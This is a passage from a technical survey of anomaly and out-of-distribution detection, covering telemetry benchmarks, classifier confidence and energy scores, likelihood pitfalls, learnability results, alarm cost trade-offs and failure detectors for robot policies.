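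Random cuts work less well on a machine with many sensors. If only one of 50 sensors shows anything odd, each cut has a 1 in 50 chance of using it, so a path of eight cuts misses that sensor 85 percent of the time. A fault that shows only in the relation between two sensors is even harder to isolate, because the tree has to cut on both. The basic method also ignores the order of readings. A temperature that is normal at noon but not at midnight looks ordinary at either time unless the designer adds the time of day or gives the forest whole windows of readings.

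### Reconstruction and prediction error

Other detectors use a residual as the score. A reconstruction model compresses a list of readings *x* into fewer numbers, then produces a restored list *x̂* from them. A neural network that does this is called an autoencoder. Training on normal data should make the model restore normal readings well and others badly. The score is the squared error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

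Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest version. It finds the directions in which normal readings vary most and keeps only an input's position along them. For the vehicle's two wheels, whose standardised speeds have a correlation of 0.9, the main direction is both wheels speeding up together. A PCA model that keeps only this direction replaces each wheel's reading with the average of the two. It restores (1.5, 1.5) perfectly but restores (1.5, −1.5) as (0, 0), a squared error of 4.5.

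It also restores (25, 25) perfectly, although no normal wheel reads 25 standard deviations above average and the pair's squared Mahalanobis distance is 658. The score misses anything, however extreme, that lies along a direction the model kept. An autoencoder can have the same weakness, though less obviously, because it may learn to restore inputs unlike any in its training data.

A prediction model forecasts the next reading from earlier ones, as a Kalman filter does, but learns how to do so from data. The best-known early example comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Spacecraft send back thousands of channels of telemetry, such as temperatures and power levels, and in 2018 most operators still relied on fixed limits for each channel. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman et al., 2018) describes a system that trains a separate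 LSTM (a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences) for each channel. Each LSTM predicts the channel's next value from its earlier values and the commands sent to the spacecraft.

Their system processed the predictions in four steps:

1. It took the absolute difference between each prediction and the actual value.
2. It smoothed these errors with a weighted average, because sudden but normal changes often produce a brief spike. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest error, for example, a single error of 10 raises the smoothed error to only 2, but five in a row raise it to 6.7.
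3. It tried thresholds from about two to ten standard deviations above the mean smoothed error. It chose the one whose removal of larger errors most reduced the mean and standard deviation of the rest, with a penalty for flagging many values or many separate stretches of time.
4. It pruned the weaker alarms. In their example, the largest errors in two flagged stretches were 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the largest normal error was 0.00994. The first drop is 23 percent and the second 7 percent. With a minimum drop of 10 percent, the system kept the first alarm and cancelled the second.

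NASA (2019) reported on a poster that the system found 80 percent of about 115 expert-labelled anomalies in old telemetry from the SMAP satellite and the Curiosity rover, including 69 percent of those that no fixed limit could catch. Pruning raised precision by 38.6 percent and lowered recall by 4.8 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that match a real event, and recall is the share of real events that raise an alarm.

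Using one network per channel lets engineers trace an alarm to the channel that triggered it. But each network receives only its own channel's readings, so a fault raises no alarm if it breaks the relation between two channels while each stays predictable on its own.

### What replaced the 2018 system

Newer tests use much more data. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) released more than 1.5 billion data points from two missions, with 844 annotated events, in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*. They compared several standard methods with an adapted version of Hundman's method. The table gives results for six channels of the first mission.

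| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Under 0.001 | 0.585 |
| Isolation forest on windows of readings | Under 0.001 | 0.738 |
| Fixed limit of five standard deviations | 0.288 | 0.169 |
| Autoencoder, limit of five standard deviations | 0.063 | 0.338 |
| Hundman's method, adapted | 0.148 | 0.894 |
| The same with pruning | 0.999 | 0.424 |

Noise and changing sampling rates caused the isolation forests to raise very many false alarms. Pruning nearly eliminated false alarms from the adapted method, but it also removed more than half of the events. This trade-off between ignoring noise and reporting anomalies was much worse than NASA had reported.

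Even the precision of 0.999 overstates how well the method works, because 690 of the 844 events in the benchmark are rare but planned, such as manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. Spacecraft operators don't consider these events anomalies, but the table counts an alarm for one of them as correct. A reset is an anomaly only if nobody commanded it, so no score computed from the readings alone can separate the two cases. On a subset of the second mission's channels, the isolation forest on windows scored 0.949 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, mostly by flagging sudden planned changes. No method accurately identified the nine real anomalies in that mission's test data.

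No single method has replaced Hundman's. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) trained networks directly on labelled anomalies. On all the monitored channels of the first mission, the best network had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.63. A detector that used the Mahalanobis distance of the readings had a precision of 0.007, or about one correct alarm in 145. This agrees with Hodge and colleagues' view that supervised detectors tend to do best where labels exist, though labels of past anomalies help little with new kinds.

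The size of the gap is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.98 for the best network, but under their event-based definition of accuracy, its precision and recall allow at most 0.56. They may have scored the networks by individual time steps and the other detectors by events. They also report results for one network that are identical to four decimal places on two missions, which suggests a copying error.

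Other work combines many detectors or uses only unlabelled data. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) feeds statistics and characteristic curve shapes into several layers of detectors. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) chooses a detection method based on each mission's statistics and retrains it every month. This approach reportedly matches or beats supervised baselines without labels. Monthly retraining is practical for a new mission with little data, but the detector could also learn to treat a fault lasting several weeks as normal.

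### A test of pretrained time-series models

Training a separate model for every machine takes a lot of resources, so researchers have tried general forecasting models already trained on time series from many fields. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, Google's TimesFM, without further training. The data covered 51 channels from a water treatment plant over seven days of normal operation and four days with anomalies.

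TimesFM was first used as a forecaster. It predicted 32 steps of each channel from the previous 100, and the errors were added across channels. The total error jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between. Once all 100 input steps came from the anomaly, TimesFM predicted the anomalous readings as accurately as normal ones. A Kalman filter adapts to a lasting sensor offset in much the same way.

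In a second test, Uray and colleagues ran an isolation forest on TimesFM's internal features. The table compares the result with simpler methods, whose scores they took from an earlier study. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.218 |
| Range check on each sensor | 0.231 |
| TimesFM features with an isolation forest | 0.480 |
| Distance from the average reading | 0.782 |
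| PCA reconstruction error | 0.833 |

PCA did better because its description of normal operation is fixed, so an anomaly that lasts for hours stays just as far from it at the end as at the start.

Uray and colleagues report an F1 close to zero for the forecasting test. This is odd because they say they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test data, and a threshold low enough to flag everything should do about as well as random guessing. The pattern of errors is more convincing than the F1 score. They recommend such models for detecting when a process changes, which would suit a machine that can store the alarm until somebody deals with it.

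Their test covers one model and one plant, and other results are more favourable. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) introduces TimeRCD, a model pretrained for anomaly detection rather than forecasting. It ranked first among pretrained models in 38 of 64 comparisons, although a simple measure of moving variance remained competitive on several datasets. *RATFM* (2025) found that pretrained forecasters beat other methods without extra training, and did better still when given a similar stretch of past data as an example. Both papers tested their own methods. Together with Uray's result, they suggest that a general model needs either training for the task or a fixed example of normal operation to compare with.

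### Distance in feature space

Distances between raw readings are of little use for comparing images, because moving a camera by a centimetre changes nearly every pixel. Detectors for images therefore usually measure distance between features, the list of numbers that a trained classifier computes just before it chooses a class. The designer runs the training images through the classifier and records the average features of each class and the covariance of the features. The score for a new image is its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) describes a variant that measures the distance to the nearest training examples instead, which avoids assuming that the features are Gaussian.

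Such a score can only use differences that the classifier learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because nothing in the task had required the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. (AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

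Too many features can also hide a difference that the classifier does represent. Suppose a classifier has 100 independent features and an unknown object shifts one of them by four standard deviations. The squared distance on that feature alone is about 16, far above the 99 percent limit of 6.63. The squared distance on all 100 features rises from an average of 100 to 116, but it varies by about 14 either way for ordinary images. Li and colleagues found this effect in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those combinations, and a choice that helped with one set of images made detection worse on others.

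Classifiers trained on only one kind of image lose even more information. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that a network trained to diagnose diseases from X-rays does not need to represent that its input is an X-ray, since every training image is one. Its features may therefore not distinguish a holiday photograph from an X-ray. The paper proves this for an idealised form of training and proposes adding features from a network pretrained on more varied images.

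*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested a similar remedy, in which a pretrained network guides the classifier's training. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the Mahalanobis score missed 25.6 percent of images from other domains without this guidance and 13.9 percent with it. The pretrained network on its own missed only 1.1 percent of these images, but it missed 81.2 percent of unfamiliar images from the classifier's own domain. The second figure matters more for a machine that should report unexpected events. A car, for example, is more likely to meet an unfamiliar object on an ordinary road than to receive an image from another domain, such as an X-ray. The paper calls detection within the classifier's own domain "largely unsolved".

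### Classifier confidence and energy

The cheapest scores need no extra training at all. A classifier gives each class *k* a number *f*ₖ, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ).

A low value for the largest class probability is a sign of unfamiliar input. Dietterich's group used this score on twigs and stream insects. A refinement called ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images.

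Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a car's classifier gives logits of 9, 4 and 3 to one image and 3, −2 and −3 to another. The largest probability is 0.991 in both cases, although the classifier found much weaker evidence for every class in the second image. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2020, keeps that information:

*E* = −ln Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ).

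It is −9.01 for the first image and −3.01 for the second, and higher energy indicates less familiar input.

Both scores fail when an unfamiliar input produces strong evidence for a known class. Boult and colleagues stressed in a 2019 survey that an unknown input need not look uncertain. Suppose a classifier separates cars from trucks by one feature *x* and calculates the probability of a car as 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*x*)). Typical cars have *x* = 3 and a probability of 0.95. An unknown object with *x* = 30 is far from every training example, yet the classifier gives it a probability of almost exactly 1. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) had already found that thresholding softmax probability helped somewhat with unknown objects but did not solve the problem of artificial images that networks classify with high confidence.

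Li and colleagues tested confidence-based scores, including energy, on 14 modern networks trained on ImageNet. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the scores missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average. On pictures of striped textures, they did little better than guessing.

Using confidence as the score also causes false alarms on familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence separates such photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A car that used this score might raise an alarm at a van with a bicycle on its roof but miss an unfamiliar object such as a mattress.

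A more accurate classifier won't necessarily fix this. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of a network and found that higher accuracy on familiar images did not generally mean better detection of unfamiliar ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that several recent studies found that scores tuned for unfamiliar input tend to be worse at catching the classifier's own mistakes, which fits Guérin and colleagues' finding that the two tasks are separate.

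### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why confidence scores work as often as they do. It holds that these scores respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network trained on cars has features for wheels and windscreens. A picture of a mattress activates few of them, so the logits are low and the energy is high, even if the network has no way to represent a mattress.

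Dietterich and Guyer drew on published studies and their own experiments with image classifiers. Unfamiliar images tend to activate a network's features more weakly than familiar ones, which lowers the logits. Scores based on logits also outperformed methods that look for outliers among the features, though those methods should have done well if new objects produced distinctive features. Li and colleagues' later result with dogs fits the hypothesis too, since a dog has most of the features a network would use to recognise a cat.

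The hypothesis predicts failures when a familiar object and a new one appear together. If the car's classifier gives an image of a van a logit of 9, it may give a similar logit to an image of a van with a mattress behind it. The energy is then about −9 in both cases, and the detector misses the mattress. Most road scenes contain something familiar, so a car would usually be in this situation.

Scoring small regions of the image separately should help, because a region that contains only mattress has few familiar features. But it also creates more chances for false alarms. With 1,000 regions and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent in each, an ordinary image has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, if the regions are independent.

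### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

A designer could use a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training data, *p*(*x*), to flag any input with a low probability density, or likelihood, but this can fail badly. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

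This happens partly because the most likely point in a high-dimensional space can be quite unlike a typical one. For example, the joint density of 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is highest when all of them are zero. But the squares of 1,000 such numbers add up to about 1,000, give or take 45, so a real sample practically never comes close to all zeros. A detector that flags low density would still rate the all-zero list as the most normal input possible. Similarly, a plain grey image can have a higher likelihood than any photograph.

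*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests whether an input is typical. A network converts each image into a list of numbers that should look like independent Gaussian noise if the image is normal. A statistical test then checks whether the list could plausibly be such noise; a list of all zeros, for example, would fail. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar input, and the designer can set its false-alarm rate in advance.

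Li and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that *p*(*x*) is the wrong quantity. They argue that deciding whether an input came from somewhere else requires comparing its likelihood under each source, using the ratio *p*(*x* | unfamiliar) ÷ *p*(*x*). In their example, each input is a single reading. Normal readings have mean 0, unfamiliar ones have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the normal readings flags readings far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger readings as more suspicious gives 0.92, because the unfamiliar readings are centred above the normal ones.

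They found the same pattern in real features, where detection of unfamiliar images improved steadily as they deliberately made a model of ImageNet features fit worse. Zhang and Wischik likewise defend the ratio as the principled score in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Others had treated it as a fix for faulty likelihoods.

However, using the ratio requires some idea of what the unfamiliar data look like. If the unfamiliar readings in the example had mean −2 instead, treating larger readings as suspicious would give an AUROC of 0.08, far worse than guessing, while the model of normal readings would still give 0.86. A designer who doesn't know whether the event will raise or lower the readings should prefer the model of normal readings.

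### What learning theory rules out

In the same example, no amount of normal data is enough to identify the best detector. The best detector depends on whether unfamiliar readings will later appear around 2 or around −2, but the training readings are identical in both cases. An algorithm that uses only the training readings therefore cannot choose correctly in both.

Fang and colleagues asked in 2022 whether OOD detection is learnable in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense, meaning that an algorithm given enough data will, with high probability, come close to the best possible detector. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend this work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They derive a condition that any learnable case must meet and prove that several broad classes of problem fail it. Without assumptions about the unfamiliar data or the set of candidate detectors,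 no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed.

This doesn't mean that detection is impossible. Fang and colleagues point out that some conditions behind their negative results may not hold in practice, and offer theoretical support for some existing methods. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), Garov and Chaudhuri relax the definition of learnability. Roughly, they let the amount of data needed vary from problem to problem instead of requiring one amount to be enough for all of them. Several negative results then become positive, and the paper provides algorithms for those cases. However, an engineer may not be able to tell beforehand from such a guarantee how much data a particular machine needs.

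### Whether the methods answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues go further than the theorists, arguing that using a classifier trained only on familiar classes to find unfamiliar input is a mistake from the outset. A distance score measures whether the features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. Input from a different distribution often does have unusual features or leave the classifier unsure, so the scores do well on some tests, but the dogs and the striped textures show that this isn't always the case.

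They also tested the usual remedies:

- Adding the distance and confidence scores together helped with some networks and datasets but not consistently.
- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of foreign images improved detection on most of their tests. It also cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have continued to recognise.
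- Measuring epistemic uncertainty became less useful as training data grew, although the number of unfamiliar things in the world stayed the same.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for objects like the examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger networks with more training data did better, but even the largest left a gap.

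Li and colleagues measured that gap by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no deployed detector could do. For the largest network, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate some images that a linear one could not.

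*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) is the closest thing to a published reply to Li and colleagues, though it is presented as complementary to their work. It traced one detector's AUROC of 0.326 to a flaw in the benchmark, which had included a class from the training data among the "unfamiliar" images. Removing that class raised the AUROC to 0.911. Some reported failures may therefore come from flawed benchmarks rather than the methods. But Li and colleagues' main argument also applies to clean benchmarks, and the paper's other results support their position.

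A better defence is that the comparison sets too high a standard. A detector that had already seen the unfamiliar images would beat one that had not, and a designer who could collect those images in advance would hardly need a general detector. In the one-reading example, the general detector's AUROC is 0.06 lower, but it works on both sides. Li and colleagues' argument is strongest against relying on a built-in score alone, since the score's errors come from the same features as the classifier's.

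They recommend directly estimating the probability that an input comes from a different source, but concede that representative examples are often impossible to collect, as in autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar objects differ each time. A car's designers could still do this in part by training an "anything else" class on debris they expect, such as mattresses and plastic bags. For objects that nobody thought to include, they could use a separate detector trained on varied images.

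## Systems trained to decide when something is wrong

A learned decision system chooses among several actions, while a threshold on an anomaly score can only raise an alarm. Designers train the system on what happened after a machine continued or stopped, so it can learn to ignore an unfamiliar billboard but respond to a familiar car parked across the lane.

Besides the current reading, such a system can also use earlier readings, the machine's planned movements and the time left to act. It may respond by slowing down, taking another reading or calling a person. Many practical systems combine a learned estimate of how likely the machine is to fail, based on past runs, with a threshold set by their designers.

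### Comparing the cost of continuing with the cost of an alarm

Let *p* be the probability, given all the readings so far, that something is wrong. If the machine continues, its expected cost is

*p* × *M*,

where *M* is the cost of a missed event. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is

(1 − *p*) × *F* + *p* × *H*,

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *H* is the cost that remains when the alarm is justified, including any damage that it came too late to prevent. If *M* is larger than *H*, the alarm is cheaper when

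*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M* − *H*).

Suppose a collision costs the delivery vehicle's owner 1,000, and any stop, needed or not, costs 10. Then *F* and *H* are both 10, and the vehicle should stop when *p* exceeds 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 percent.

The cost of delay matters once the vehicle has another option, such as creeping forward while a remote operator looks at the camera image. Suppose the operator's time costs 2. If the danger is real, the owner also pays 10 for the stop and an average of 100 for damage during the wait, so the expected cost of asking the operator is 2 + 110*p*.

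| Probability that something is wrong | Continue | Ask the operator | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 13 | 10 |

Asking has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.2 and 7 percent. If the vehicle moves so fast that the loss from waiting is 900 instead of 100, asking is never the best choice.

Designers can build penalties for missed events, false alarms and delay into training. When a model learns from labelled examples, they can make each missed event count more than each false alarm. In reinforcement learning, they can subtract the penalties from the reward, including a small one for every moment of delay. Badly chosen penalties lead to bad behaviour, as in the motorway simulation whose reward put too little weight on crashes.

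Estimating *p* is harder because *p* depends on how often each possible cause produces such a reading, which a novelty score does not measure. The range-finder reading of 17.0 m scored 36 whether it came from a person or a stray reflection. A system needs past examples of both to learn how likely each is, but no such examples exist for events that nobody foresaw. The main objection to learned decision systems is therefore that a monitor trained on known failures may fail on new ones.

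### False alarms in intensive care

Bedside monitors in intensive care raise so many false alarms that staff respond more slowly to real ones. In 2015, the medical data archive PhysioNet ran a public competition to suppress the false alarms. Clifford and colleagues, who organised it, collected 1,250 recordings in which a monitor had raised an alarm for one of five dangerous heart rhythms. At least two experts had to agree on whether each alarm was true. The organisers released 750 recordings for training, with 294 true alarms and 456 false ones, and kept 500 for testing.

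Each recording contained five minutes of signals before the alarm, including the heart's electrical activity and the pulse in a finger or an artery. If the electrical signal goes flat but the pulse continues, an electrode has probably come loose. The task therefore partly involved comparing sensors, but with labelled examples to learn from.

The scoring rule counted each suppressed true alarm five times:

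score = 100 × correct decisions ÷ (correct decisions + false alarms kept + 5 × true alarms suppressed).

On the training set, a program that suppressed nothing would score 39, and one that suppressed everything would score 24.

Even a factor of five may be too low. Only six of the 58 training alarms for ventricular flutter or fibrillation, in which the heart no longer pumps effectively, were true. A program that suppressed all 58 and kept every other alarm would score 44, compared with 39 for a program that kept every alarm, even though it would silence the alarms of six patients who needed immediate treatment.

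The best real-time entry, by Plesinger and colleagues, scored about 81 on the hidden test set. It used fuzzy logic to combine hand-designed tests of the signals, rather than a large neural network. In a separate event, programs could also use data from the 30 seconds after the alarm. This raised the best score to about 85, but would delay the decision for a real patient.

These results are more than a decade old. In 2023, Lehman and colleagues released a larger successor dataset, VTaC, with over 5,000 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, the rhythm wrongly reported in 252 of the 456 false alarms in the 2015 training set. The alarms come from three American hospitals and three makers of monitors, which allows a fairer test of whether a program works on equipment it was not trained on. All such programs classify only alarms that a monitor has already raised, so they cannot detect an event that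 the monitor missed.

### Changes in sensing and changes in how the world responds

A robot's actions affect its next sensor readings, whereas suppressing a hospital alarm doesn't change the patient's pulse. Something can therefore go wrong for a robot in two ways. The same surroundings may produce different readings, as when mud covers a camera, or the same action may have a different effect, as when a wet floor doubles the robot's braking distance.

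Let *s* be the state of the world, *o* the observation and *a* the action. Mud changes *p*(*o* | *s*), the probability of each observation in a given state, while the wet floor changes *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability of each next state *s*′ after an action. If the water is invisible, every image of the floor looks normal, so a detector that scores one image at a time cannot find anything wrong. A detector that predicts the next state from the current state and the action can detect the problem, because the vehicle keeps ending up further forward than predicted. The Kalman filter's residuals revealed wheel slip in the same way.

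In 2021, Danesh and Fern proposed tests for this second kind of change under the name "out-of-distribution dynamics detection". Nasvytis and colleagues (2024) tested detectors for reinforcement learning agents on disturbances in which each value depends on earlier ones. These disturbances can change how readings follow one another while keeping every reading within its normal range. Leading detectors missed them, but a method that extracted features from stretches of readings and passed them to isolation forests did much better. This suggests that the leading detectors failed because they ignored the order of the readings.

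### From detection to an emergency action

Detecting a problem does not tell a machine what to do about it. Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021), in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, describe a module that does both. It watches a simulated car and takes over the controls when the camera images become too unfamiliar. It works as follows:

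1. Before deployment, the designers train an autoencoder on 72,000 images from an hour of simulated driving without obstacles.
2. Twenty times a second, the module computes the autoencoder's reconstruction error for the current image.
3. It fits a curve to the last 15 errors and extends it seven steps, or 0.35 seconds, into the future. If at least the last three projected errors exceed a threshold, it takes control for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds.
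4. At each of those steps, it chooses a steering angle and an amount of braking or throttle, then measures how fast the smoothed error is rising.
5. It uses these measurements to update a statistical model that estimates, for every possible action, how fast the error would rise and how uncertain that estimate is. It favours uncertain actions during the first five steps in order to explore, and afterwards picks the action with the best estimate. Older measurements count for less because the situation keeps changing.

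The module minimises how fast the error rises, not the error itself. If the car is heading for an obstacle it cannot steer around, the obstacle will fill more of the image whatever the module does, but braking slows this down.

Maguire and colleagues tested the module with nine stationary obstacles, including a garbage container, a vending machine and several cars. Without the module, the car hit all nine. At 20 km/h, the module avoided 71 percent of collisions, compared with 24 percent for random actions. At 30 km/h, with the researchers triggering the response by hand, the module avoided 69 percent and random actions avoided 25 percent. Results were worst on curved roads, where one obstacle could be avoided in only 25 percent of runs at 30 km/h.

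Random actions are a weak comparison. The module typically detected an obstacle from about 8 m away, and a car braking at 8 m/s², a normal rate on dry asphalt, stops from 20 km/h in about 2 m. Braking fully at every alarm might therefore have avoided nearly all the collisions, but Maguire and colleagues did not test this rule. Their method would be more useful for a machine whose designers don't know a safe default action.

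It also relies on familiar views being safe. In some runs, the error fell when the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the image. Turning was a good response to a parked car, but it would also lower the error if traffic were approaching in that lane from outside the camera's view. The researchers reported no false-alarm rate and set the detection threshold separately for each scenario.

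### Agents that cope without detecting novelty

The emergency module has to detect a problem before it can respond. Experiments funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, suggest that some agents can manage without this step. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) summarises DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built agents for tasks such as Monopoly, Minecraft and image recognition. Six other teams designed sudden changes to these tasks and kept them secret so that the builders could not prepare for specific ones.

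The programme distinguished eight types of novelty, which the paper illustrates with chess. If rooks and bishops swap their starting squares, an agent can see the change before it moves. If the change is in how the world responds, so that capturing an opponent's piece removes the agent's own piece instead, the board looks normal until the agent makes a capture.

Each trial began normally and changed at a point unknown to the agent. A detection counted as correct only if the agent reported novelty after the change and not before. Separate measures compared its performance with that of a standard agent that had no means of handling novelty:

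reaction = agent's performance after the change ÷ standard agent's performance before it;

advantage = agent's performance after the change ÷ the sum of both agents' performance after it.

Suppose the standard agent wins 80 percent of games before the change and 30 percent afterwards, while the new agent wins 60 percent afterwards. The new agent's reaction score is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. Its advantage is 60 ÷ (60 + 30) = 0.67, where 0.5 would mean the two agents did equally well.

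Holder and colleagues report that agents' performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents were robust because their methods did not rely on the details that had changed. For example, an agent that works out each chess move from the current board may play well with swapped pieces without detecting the change. Describing the novelty also did not help agents much in adapting to it. Detection takes computing time and attention away from the task, so designers have to balance the two.

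The secrecy makes this better evidence about unforeseen events than tests in which the same people build the agent and choose the surprises. It also makes the results hard for outsiders to check, a limitation stated in the paper, and the summary includes no scores showing how weak the link between detection and performance was. In a related study of physical puzzles, people handled novelty better than the AI agents. A robust agent that never detects a change also cannot warn anyone about it, which matters if the cause is a leaking pipe that will flood the floor.

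### Detecting robot failures from successful runs

A robot arm that has dropped a glass cannot recover by adapting, so it is useful to warn a person before the task fails. A robot's policy is the model that chooses its movements. The policies in the tests below learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. They plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part, then plan again.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained their detectors only on successful runs, because a robot can fail in too many ways to list. Their method, FAIL-Detect, computes a score from the robot's observations or planned actions and compares it with a threshold that varies during the task. The most consistent score came from a network that converts familiar observations into numbers resembling Gaussian noise. A larger sum of the squares of the network's outputs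 indicates a less familiar observation.

They tested it on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed Franka robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50 percent. The best-performing score in each test averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the robot. A designer who had to choose one score in advance would do somewhat worse. Most warnings came before a successful run would have ended.

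The results were worse when the researchers changed the scene by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula beside it, or by giving the robot a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones. With thresholds set on ordinary runs, some detectors flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed scene helped, but an operator cannot collect such runs for an event that has just happened.

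Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to separate harmless novelty from failure with FIPER, a detector that combines two signals. The first is how unfamiliar the observations are. A small network is trained to imitate a fixed random network on familiar observations, and its errors grow on unfamiliar ones. The second is the policy's uncertainty over actions, measured as the entropy of many plans sampled for the same moment. Entropy is low if the plans fall into a few clear groups and high if they are scattered. Variance would be a poor measure here because a competent robot may have two good plans that differ widely, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right.

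FIPER sums each signal over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums are too high. It needed 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real ones (folding a rope and pushing a chair). The table shows averages over all five tasks and gives the warning time as a share of the maximum task length.

| Alarm rule | Threshold during the task | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Time of warning |
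|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | Varies | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both signals high | Fixed | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either signal high | Varies | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Either signal high | Fixed | 93% | 43% | 20% |

Requiring both signals clearly reduced false alarms, but at the setting that caught 91 percent of failures, more than a third of successful runs set off the alarm. An older detector that used only the distance from familiar observations did worse, flagging about three quarters of successful runs. These figures are probably a little optimistic for all the detectors, because Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that gave the best results across the same five tasks.

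Sampling many plans is too slow for the largest policies, vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only calculations that a VLA model already makes or can make with little extra computation. Its detector measures the Mahalanobis distance of the model's internal features from those in its training data. It also compares each new plan with the unused end of the previous one. If the previous plan moved the robot's hand left and the new one moves it right, the difference is large. This difference works like a residual, with an earlier plan in place of a predicted reading. Since a robot that is working well also sometimes changes its plan, the detector smooths the difference over time.

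VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either signal is too high, the opposite of FIPER's rule. Its designers argue that the signals catch different failures, because a robot can move smoothly while doing the wrong thing. They tested it on six real tasks with about 80 runs of each policy, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On a task with blocks, comparing plans alone scored 0.95, the feature distance alone 0.73 and the combination 0.81. On a task with a drawer, the scores were 0.62, 0.69 and 0.68 respectively. The combination is therefore a hedge for a designer who doesn't know which failures to expect, though it does not always beat the better of the two signals. Its scores also varied widely, from 1.00 for one policy on a kitchen task to 0.63 for another on a task with cups.

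### Learning from failed runs

*SAFE* (2025) instead trains one detector on both successful and failed runs of many tasks. The paper observes that a VLA model's internal features tend to move into the same region when the robot is failing, whatever the task. At each step, a small network maps these features to a number between 0 and 1, where higher means failure is more likely. In one version, the failure score *sₜ* is the sum of these numbers up to step *t*. Training pushes *sₜ* up at every step of failed runs and down at every step of successful ones.

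This sum penalises delay during training. In a run of 100 steps, a suspicion at the first step counts towards all 100 scores, while a suspicion at the last step counts towards only one. Training therefore gives the largest reward for early warnings about runs that fail, and the largest penalty for early suspicions about runs that succeed. The formula gives failed and successful runs the same weight, so a designer who considers a missed failure worse than a false alarm has to adjust the threshold after training.

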